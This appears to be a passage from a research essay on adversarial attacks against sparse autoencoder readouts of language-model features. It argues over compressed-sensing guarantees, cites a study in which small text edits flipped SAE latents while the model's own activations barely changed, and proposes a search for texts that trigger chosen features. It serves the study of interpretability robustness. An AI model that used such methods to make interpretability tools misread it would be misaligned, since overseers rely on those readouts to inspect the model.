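The uniform guarantee for ℓ₁ minimisation holds even against an opponent who has seen the code, so Gorton and Lewis are wrong to write that compressed sensing guarantees reconstruction only under random conditions, not adversarial ones. The high probability in such theorems usually refers to drawing the code, not the input. An opponent limited to k features with values between 0 and 1 also can't raise the interference above k times the coherence. An attack therefore has to exploit a readout weaker than ℓ₁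 minimisation or make the input less sparse.

Text gives an attacker less freedom than pixels, because words cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts. Even so, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that tiny changes to a text could manipulate which SAE latents activated in most of the scenarios they tested, while the language model's own activations hardly changed. Text inputs can therefore cause misreadings, but these are errors in the SAE's readout, and a latent near its threshold can switch on or off without much interference.

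None of these attacks started from a harmful active set and searched for an input that produces it. A direct test would be to choose one readout in a language model, list the k features that disturb it most, and search for a text that turns on those features and few others. The search should limit the total number of active features, so that finding such a text would be evidence against the every-input guarantee itself. Not finding one would be harder to interpret, because a better search might still succeed.
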